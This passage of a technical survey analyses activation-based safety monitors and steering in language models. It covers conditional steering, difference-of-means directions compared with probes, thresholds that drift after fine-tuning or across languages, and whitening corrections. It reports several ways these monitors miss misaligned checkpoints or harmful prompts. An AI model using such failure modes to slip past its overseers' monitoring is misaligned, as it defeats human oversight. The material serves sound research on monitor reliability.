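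CAST gave less consistent results in an independent comparison. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applied it to six Llama and Gemma models and five kinds of harm. For prompts about crime, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.8% of the harmful ones and 1.8% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.2-1B refused 65.4% and 48.6%, the same rates as with unconditional steering, so the switch apparently always turned steering on. Llama-3.2-3B refused only 9.8% of harmful sexual prompts. The paper lists a single layer and threshold for each model, and different kinds of harm may need different ones. Kasliwal and colleagues were also testing CAST as a rival to their own method.

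*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that varying steering strength continuously works better than switching steering on and off. Applying steering only when a condition is met also doesn't make the steering itself safe. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found that conditional steering against hallucination left Llama-3.1-8B partly jailbroken and more openly biased.

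Cosine can be combined with a baseline. To measure how personas affect a model, *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) takes the cosine between the model's average answer state and an empathy direction, then subtracts the score for a neutral persona in the same conversations. The tools therefore differ in both the score they use and the baseline they subtract.

| Tool | Score | Baseline it subtracts |
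|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors, data flagging | Projection | The model's own answer |
| DataShield | Projection | The last token of the prompt |
| Seven-trait monitor | Projection | The model before fine-tuning |
| Assistant axis | Projection | None |
| CAST | Absolute cosine | None |
| *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* | Cosine | A neutral persona |

### When does a linear probe do better?

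Most of these monitors use a difference between two averages as their direction. A linear probe learns its direction from labelled states and can give less weight to noisy coordinates. Let δ be the difference between the averages of two classes, and Σ the covariance matrix within each class. Along a direction w, the distance between the classes in standard deviations is

separation(w) = ⟨w, δ⟩ / √(wᵀΣw)

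If δ = (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 100 and 1, the separation along δ is 2/√101 = 0.20. For any direction w, substituting u = Σ^(1/2)w turns the separation into ⟨u, Σ^(−1/2)δ⟩/‖u‖, which is largest when u points along Σ^(−1/2)δ. The best w is therefore Σ⁻¹δ, which here is (0.01, 1) and gives a separation of √1.01 = 1.00. For normally distributed classes, this raises the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.76. The difference of means separates the classes less well because half of the gap between them lies along the noisy first coordinate.

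*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) measured this loss on real hidden states, using pairs of factual and hallucinated texts from three datasets and three models of about 7 billion parameters. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.834, and a logistic regression probe had 0.952. A method that estimates Σ and uses Σ⁻¹δ reached 0.920, so uneven variance explains most of the gap.

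They also removed the states' component along δ, which lowered a probe's AUROC to 0.499, and concluded that this direction is necessary. But removing that component makes the two class averages identical, so almost any linear probe would then fail. In the example above, removing the component along (1, 1) also makes the averages identical, even though (1, 1) was a poor direction for detection.

On other tasks, the simple direction does just as well. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark with 500 concepts to detect in text, found no significant difference between the two methods. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), both methods separated reasoning problems from factual questions in the small model Qwen3-0.6B with an AUROC of 1.00. That task was easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.99.

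The angle between the two directions doesn't show how much accuracy could be lost. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between them of 0.94 to 0.99 in three cases and 0.80 in a fourth. In the example above, the cosine is 0.71, but the separation differs fivefold.

A probe can also do worse on new data, because it relies on correlations that may not hold in that data. Suppose δ = (1, 0), both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The probe learns the direction (1, −0.9), which uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. Its separation is 2.29, compared with 1 for the difference of means. If the correlation disappears in new data, the probe's separation falls to 0.74, while that of the difference of means stays at 1.

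Evidence that this happens with real states is limited. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that difference-of-means directions for true and false statements were about as accurate as other probes on new kinds of statement, but changing the model's states along them affected its output more. Nghiem and colleagues found a clearer advantage for monitors that combine their projections in a simpler way. When they applied monitors trained on the smaller models to Qwen 14B without retraining, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and the linear regression missed 34.5%.

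### Does the threshold survive a change?

A threshold can fail even if the score still ranks cases well. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and then applied it to models with all their weights fine-tuned. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the share of dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed rose from about 2% to nearly 22%. Recalibrating often helps. On Qwen 14B, it cut the random forest's miss rate from 100% to 16.4%. But it didn't restore reliable detection when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned.

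Further training can also change the direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly available version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. The difference-of-means directions in the two models had an average cosine of 0.45, so less than half of the gap between the classes would lie along the old direction. A probe retrained on the new model had an AUROC of 1.00, so the information was still there, but a monitor using the old direction might have missed it.

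Thresholds differ between models even for the same method. Lee and colleagues report that CAST worked with thresholds of 0.0 to 0.1 on Hermes 2 Pro but needed 0.4 to 0.6 to detect harmful prompts on Zephyr, a model of similar size. Raw projections vary even more because they depend on the length of the hidden states. Nghiem and colleagues found that the average length differed about 80-fold among their models, so they divide projections by each model's average before comparing models.

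The best layer for detecting hallucinations also varies by model. Lee, Seo and Lim found that it was layer 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. Always using the middle layer lowered the AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.941, but each layer still needs its own direction and threshold. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for truth do not transfer between layers, instructions, or easier and harder tasks.

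When a monitor averages over tokens, prompt length affects whether a state crosses a cosine threshold, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. In the earlier setting, there are 4,096 coordinates, a shared mean of length 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. If the average state has a projection of 1 onto v, its cosine is about 0.044 for a 10-token prompt and 0.084 for a 100-token prompt. Only the longer prompt would cross a threshold of 0.048, although both have the same amount of the trait. The expected projection is 1 for both prompts, but the projection's standard deviation is 0.32 for the short one and 0.10 for the long one, so the error rates of a projection threshold would still depend on length.

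The direction itself can also reflect prompt length. In Nabi's first comparison, maths problems were so much longer than factual questions that length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994, so a monitor based on that comparison could have mostly detected length. Matching the prompt lengths reduced the AUROC for length to 0.66.

A threshold set in one language may fail in another, even if the direction transfers. Kasliwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which the refusal direction carried over from one language to another. But the shared mean depends on the kind of text, as Tuomi found for prose and code, and a different mean in another language would shift every projection by the same amount. Suppose harmless English prompts have projections around 2 and harmful ones around 6, so a threshold of 4 separates them. If another language adds 3 to both, the harmless prompts have projections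 around 5 and the monitor flags them all. A developer can detect such a shift by scoring ordinary prompts in each language, but also needs harmful examples to measure how many the monitor misses. Even then, the measured error rates apply only to ordinary use, not to deliberate attempts to evade the monitor.

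## Do whitening and other corrections repair the score?

A tool can correct stored copies of a model's vectors before it compares them, which leaves the running model unchanged. The usual corrections, from the mildest to the most drastic, are:

- Centring subtracts the mean, giving h − μ. This removes the shared mean.
- Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, giving (h_j − μ_j)/σ_j. This removes outlier dimensions but not correlations between coordinates.
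- Top-direction removal subtracts the centred state's components along the k strongest principal directions, giving (h − μ) − Σ ⟨h − μ, u_i⟩ u_i. This works even when a dominant direction lies across many coordinates, but it also deletes any information in those directions.
- Whitening rescales the centred states so that every direction has variance 1. This removes all correlations and all differences in variance.

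A developer can also retrain the encoder contrastively, which changes the vectors themselves.

These corrections can give very different scores. Suppose a layer has the mean (0, 0, 100). The first two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the third has variance 400 and is uncorrelated with them. For the states (3, 2, 120) and (2, 3, 80), the cosines are:

| Correction | Cosine |
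|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Centring | −0.94 |
| Standardising | 0.79 |
| Removing the top direction | 0.92 |
| Removing the top two directions | −1.00 |
| Whitening | 0.05 |

Any of these scores could be the useful one. If the third coordinate carries the property the tool needs, centring is enough and the other corrections hide it. If the property is the difference between the first two coordinates, the only correction that isolates it is removing two directions.

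Centring can't make the variance more even, though researchers sometimes credit it with doing so. Rudman and Eickhoff point out that the covariance doesn't depend on the mean. They also note that most tests of removing the top directions have used word similarity, which is a narrow basis for recommending the method. In Parupudi's comparison of 19 encoders, removing ten directions helped the uneven encoders and slightly hurt the even ones.

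### Where does the whitened cosine come from?

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the states, and write it as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and Λ has their variances on its diagonal. Whitening multiplies each centred state by a matrix W chosen so that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. The inner product of two whitened vectors is then

⟨Wu, Wv⟩ = uᵀWᵀWv = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

and dividing by their lengths gives

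cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here u and v are centred states, or differences between states, in which the mean has already cancelled.

The two common choices of W are PCA whitening, Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, and ZCA whitening, UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. ZCA rotates the rescaled vectors back to the original axes. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) explain in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that ZCA moves the vectors less than any other whitening transformation. But both choices satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, so they give identical cosines.

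PCA whitening makes it easy to keep only the strongest components, and dropping the others changes the cosines. Su and colleagues proposed this truncated version in 2021. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses it to choose training examples, and notes that the shorter vectors also save storage and speed up search.

### Does whitening improve sentence similarity?

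Su and colleagues reported better sentence-similarity scores for BERT after whitening. A week later, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, reported similar gains on seven datasets with human ratings. They averaged each sentence's token vectors from the first and last layers. Their score was the Spearman correlation between cosines and ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Seven datasets, before | Seven datasets, whitened | SICK only, before | SICK only, whitened |
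|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa | 59.5 | 67.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| DistilBERT | 64.1 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| LaBSE | 71.6 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 63.3 |

Whitening lowered every model's score on SICK, one of the seven datasets, although Huang and colleagues call the improvement consistent. LaBSE, the only model trained to give related sentences similar vectors, gained almost nothing overall. The choice of pooling method affected scores far more than whitening did. BERT scored 33.5 with the first token's last-layer vector and 63.0 with the two-layer average.

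Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, reproduced the gain for BERT and also found one for LLaMA. But whitening lowered the score of OpenAI's encoder and generally didn't help encoders fine-tuned for sentence similarity. This fits Parupudi's finding that such encoders mostly had little unevenness to correct.

### Why did whitening hurt classification?

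Forooghi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the vectors of eight models, using seven datasets. Whitening lowered the average accuracy from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT, from 84.5% to 77.3% for OpenAI's encoder and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 cases in their table and rose by 0.14 points in the other, although they say it fell in every case.

In principle, a linear classifier can undo whitening, because any weighted sum of the original coordinates is also a weighted sum of the whitened ones. The loss must therefore come from how well the classifier learns from limited data. LLaMA's vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Its accuracy fell by about 30 points on datasets with 3,777 and 5,956 texts, but by 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with more than 8,500. (It fell by only 5 points on the smallest dataset, MRPC, but about two-thirds of MRPC's pairs have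 the same label, so guessing already does fairly well.)

With few enough texts, whitening makes every pair equally similar. For example, whitening any three points in a plane with their own covariance produces an equilateral triangle, unless the points lie on a line. Any two corners of that triangle have a cosine of −0.5 when measured from its centre. In general, if n points vary along n − 1 directions, whitening gives every pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1). A tool that whitened 3,777 texts with 4,096 coordinates this way would give two near-duplicates the same score as two unrelated texts. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) likewise argues that whitening training data can reduce or prevent generalisation.

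### Can more even variance do harm?

Whitening can also hurt when there is plenty of data. It makes variance even across directions, but Rudman and Eickhoff found that making variance less even tended to improve fine-tuned models. They cite an argument by Mickus and colleagues (2024) that even variance is incompatible with clustering, and a good classifier needs the examples of each class to cluster together.

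Whitening can shrink the difference between harmful and harmless prompts as if it were a distortion. Suppose harmful prompts have the value 10 on one coordinate and harmless prompts have −10, while 99 other coordinates contain independent noise with variance 1. Two harmful prompts have an average cosine of about 100/199 = 0.50, and a harmful and a harmless prompt average about −0.50. The first coordinate has variance 100, so whitening divides it by 10. The averages become about 0.01 and −0.01, while individual scores vary by about 0.1 because of noise.

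Rudman and Eickhoff's experiments are only indirect evidence about whitening, because they changed the variance during fine-tuning, while whitening stored copies of the representations doesn't require the model to adjust. Rudman and Eickhoff acknowledge that fine-tuning gives a model few steps to adjust, and that encouraging even variance from the start of pretraining might turn out differently.

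### What happens to bias tests?

Ono and colleagues tested whitening on the word embedding association test, a measure of social bias. The test scores each word by its average cosine with one set of words, such as pleasant ones, minus its average cosine with another, such as unpleasant ones. It compares these scores between two groups of words, such as European-American and African-American names. The researchers ran ten such tests on seven models, using ZCA whitening fitted to as many as 100,000 Wikipedia texts.

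GPT-2 benefited most. The average cosine between its random vectors fell from 0.997 to 0.001, and the correlation between its word cosines and human ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62. Sentence similarity got worse for some other models, with the correlation on a standard benchmark falling from 0.63 to 0.58 for BERT and from 0.84 to 0.79 for SimCSE, a contrastively trained version of BERT.

Whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of the 70 tests. Twelve results lost significance and ten gained it. Some changes look like corrections. Before whitening, GPT-2 associated weapons with pleasant words more strongly than it did musical instruments, with an effect size of −0.87. Whitening reversed the association, giving an effect size of 1.05, in line with one of the most robust associations in people.

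The tests of racial bias are harder to interpret. They account for eight of the twelve results that lost significance, and the experiment doesn't show whether the original scores exaggerated the bias or whitening hid it. The average cosine also doesn't predict how many of a model's results change. RoBERTa had an average of 0.95 and only one changed result, while word2vec had an average of 0.06 and three changed results. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without the correction. They also acknowledge that they didn't test how much the results depend on the reference texts or on the small constant they added to the variances.

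### Does whitening make different encoders comparable?

Whitening has a theoretical advantage when two encoders represent the same texts differently. Suppose one encoder's vectors are x and the other's are Ax + c, where A is an invertible matrix. The second encoder's covariance is AΣAᵀ, so for a text x and a reference text a, its whitened inner product is

(A(x − μ))ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(a − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

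This is the same as in the first encoder. (The causal inner product is unaffected by stretched unembeddings for the same reason.)

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) used whitened inner products to transfer classifiers between encoders. It described each text by its similarities to 300 reference points, called anchors. A sentiment classifier trained on a German encoder scored 67% on a French one with random anchors and cosine similarity, and 92% with whitened inner products and anchors chosen by training. When sentences were matched between GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the share of correct matches rose from 1.7% to 95.7%.

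Whitening alone doesn't explain these gains, because the large improvement in classification needed both whitening and learned anchors. With random anchors, whitening often did worse than cosine, and learned anchors with cosine did little better than random anchors with cosine. Svendsen and colleagues also kept the vectors' lengths, so they compared cosine with a whitened inner product, not a whitened cosine.

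Another study found that the benefit of whitening depends on how a tool combines its vectors. Witt and Habibi Gharakheili (2026), in *Semantic Matching of Behavioral Primitives for MUD-Based IoT Device Identification*, used the encoder BGE-M3 to identify smart devices by comparing their network rules. When they averaged all of a device's rule vectors, whitening raised accuracy by 14 to 38 percentage points. When they matched each rule separately, the change ranged from −0.2 to +25 points. Whitening should help more with averaged vectors, because averaging gives the shared mean more weight. The study also shows that whitening can help a trained encoder when all the texts are of one narrow kind.

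### Is it better to retrain the encoder?

Contrastive training reduces the distortion at its source. For a batch of B pairs of related texts with vectors x_i and y_i, a common loss is

−(1/B) Σ_i log [ exp(cos(x_i, y_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(x_i, y_j)/τ) ]

where τ is a small constant, such as 0.1. The loss is low only when each text is much closer to its partner than to the other texts in the batch. A large shared mean squeezes all the cosines together and keeps the loss high, so training has a reason to reduce it.

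Ono and colleagues' measurements allow a rough comparison with whitening.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Correlation with ratings, words | Correlation with ratings, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| BERT, whitened | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| BERT, retrained (SimCSE) | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, whitened | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
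| RoBERTa, retrained (SimCSE) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Retraining improved sentence similarity far more, even though it left the average cosine well above zero. The comparison isn't exact for BERT, because the retrained model started from a version that ignores capital letters. Retraining suits tools that compare texts, such as those that remove duplicates. It can't replace whitening in a tool that monitors or steers a particular model, because the retrained copy's hidden states differ from that model's.

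### A safety result that depends on whitening

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, use a whitened cosine to explain why harmless training data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 10,000 reasoning examples without harmful content. The 3B model's rate of compliance with harmful prompts rose from 10.0% to 20.3%, and the 7B model's rose from 13.3% to 25.3%.

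To find out why, the researchers compared two directions at every layer. The safety direction is the average state after a refusal minus the average state after a compliant answer, over 520 harmful prompts. The reasoning direction is the average state after correct solutions minus the average state after the model's own wrong ones. In the 3B model, the whitened cosine between the two directions falls from +0.47 in the first layer to about −0.2 in many late layers, and in the 7B model it falls from +0.26 to −0.75. Zhu and colleagues conclude that improving a model's reasoning moves it away from refusing.

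They estimated each layer's covariance from only 600 states, and added a constant of 0.001, called a ridge term, to the variance in every direction so that they could invert the matrix. After centring, 600 states can vary along at most 599 directions. The 3B model has 2,048 coordinates, so at least 1,449 directions have no variance in the sample. The 7B model has 3,584 coordinates, so at least 2,985 have none. In these directions the estimated variance is just the ridge term, so the inverse gives them a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with a variance of 1.

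A small component outside the sampled directions can therefore determine the score. Suppose both vectors have length 1, with 90% of their squared length in sampled directions of variance 1 and 10% in unsampled ones. If the sampled parts have a cosine of 0.8 and the unsampled parts −0.2, the ordinary cosine is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70. The whitened cosine is

(0.9 × 0.8 − 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 1,000 × 0.1) = −0.19

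The sign has reversed, and 99% of each whitened vector's squared length comes from directions about which the sample has no information.

Zhu and colleagues don't report how much of the two directions lies in the sampled space. Some of their length probably lies outside it, because the 600 states come from the ends of prompts and the directions come from the ends of full answers. A random direction would have about 71% of its squared length outside the space in the 3B model and 83% in the 7B model. They also don't report ordinary cosines for comparison or results with other ridge terms. They report that the largest variance is less than 400,000 times the smallest, which means a computer can invert the matrix accurately, but the estimated variances could still be wrong.

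The cosine between two random directions in a 1,449-dimensional space has a standard deviation of 0.026, so the late-layer cosines are too far from zero to be chance. But they could reflect differences in writing style, because the correct solutions are published reference answers, the wrong ones are the model's own writing, and every refusal uses the same template.

The behavioural results don't follow the cosine closely either. The remedy penalises any movement of the hidden states along the safety direction during fine-tuning, measured by an ordinary projection:

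penalty = 0.5 × average over the chosen layers of ⟨h_new − h_old, s⟩²

The penalty reduced harmful compliance to 10.0% in the 3B model and 11.3% in the 7B model. In the 7B model, it was applied to layers 15 to 19, which the researchers had chosen with CKA. The cosines are much more negative from layer 20 onwards, but extending the penalty to layer 23 raised harmful compliance to 19.3%. The penalty is therefore a promising method that doesn't depend on the whitened cosine being accurate.

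### How many states does whitening need?

Centring a layer with 4,096 coordinates requires estimating 4,096 numbers, and standardising it requires estimating 8,192. Whitening requires estimating about 8.4 million, because the covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of coordinates.

Whitening needs many more states than coordinates to estimate variances accurately. If the data are normally distributed with a true variance of 1 in every direction, the estimated variances of the principal directions range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², where n is the number of states and d the number of coordinates. That range is 0.09 to 2.9 with twice as many states as coordinates, 0.47 to 1.7 with ten times as many, and 0.81 to 1.21 with a hundred times as many. Whitening would amplify the directions that happened to vary little in the sample.

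One remedy is to drop the weak directions. Witt and Habibi Gharakheili kept 256 of 1,024 components, so their score never used directions without variance in the sample. Another is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with an even one:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ v̄ I

where v̄ is the average variance and I is the identity matrix. Svendsen and colleagues used λ = 0.15 (plus a negligible ridge term), so no direction can have a weight above about 6.7/v̄. Unlike a fixed ridge term of 0.001, this limit adapts to the scale of the layer. Shrinkage does break the exact agreement between encoders that makes whitening attractive in theory.

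Shrinkage can also mix in a covariance from a much larger sample instead of an even one. In a simulation, Rudman and Eickhoff mixed the covariance of 700 points with that of 75,000 others and got a much more stable estimate of how evenly the variance was spread over 768 coordinates. For real models, they computed the larger-sample covariance from 250,000 token states. A developer with access to the model can usually do the same, since collecting states requires only unlabelled text.

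### Do the corrections help steering and monitoring?

For steering, the simplest correction is mean-centring, which Jorgensen and colleagues proposed in 2023. It subtracts the average state over general text from the average state over texts with the target property:

s = (1/N) Σ h_i − μ

Using the true mean as the baseline is useful when the target has no natural opposite. It also avoids the false similarity between steering vectors that share a "neutral" baseline, which arises because each vector includes that baseline's deviation from the true mean.

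*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) compares a plain and a whitened method of building a concept direction in two LLaMA-2 chat models. Both methods take the differences between pairs of states, divide each by its length, and add up the results. The plain method uses the ordinary length, while the whitened method measures length after a transformation based on the covariance of the unembeddings. The two methods produced almost the same directions.

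Nguyen and Leng attribute the small difference to the unembeddings' fairly even variance, but the method makes a large difference unlikely. The transformation changes how much each pair counts but not the direction of its difference. If all the pairs' differences pointed the same way, the two versions would agree exactly, whatever the covariance. The result is therefore little evidence about whether whitening changes the cosine between two steering vectors.

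The evidence is better for monitoring. *The Geometry of Truth* shows that a probe with the score δᵀΣ⁻¹h, where δ is the difference between two class averages, is equivalent to whitening δ and h and taking their inner product. In Lee, Seo and Lim's hallucination tests, this correction closed most of the gap to a trained probe. A probe benefits because its direction comes from labelled examples. In the example with 99 noisy coordinates, a probe would use only the first coordinate and separate the prompts perfectly, with or without whitening. The whitened cosine between two prompts fails there because it weights all 100 coordinates equally.

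### Variance is not importance

Whitening treats differences in variance between directions as something to remove, but a model may rely heavily on a direction that varies a lot, or not use one that hardly varies. For example, whitening multiplies a coordinate with a variance of 0.0001 by 100, even if later layers don't use it. Standardising and top-direction removal make similar assumptions. To measure a direction's importance, a researcher has to change the states along it and see how the output changes, as Timkey and van Schijndel did for single coordinates.

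The variances also depend on the reference texts. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a whitened cosine of 0.8 if both coordinates have variance 1 in the reference texts. If the texts also include program code, and this raises the variance of the first coordinate to 100, the whitened cosine becomes −0.83, even though the model and the two vectors are the same.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, half of the 600 reference prompts were harmful and half were harmless. This mix increases the variance along the directions that separate the two kinds of prompt, so whitening gives those directions less weight. Some of them may also affect whether the model refuses. A covariance estimated from ordinary conversations, with few harmful prompts, would give those directions more weight and could change the cosine between the same two vectors.
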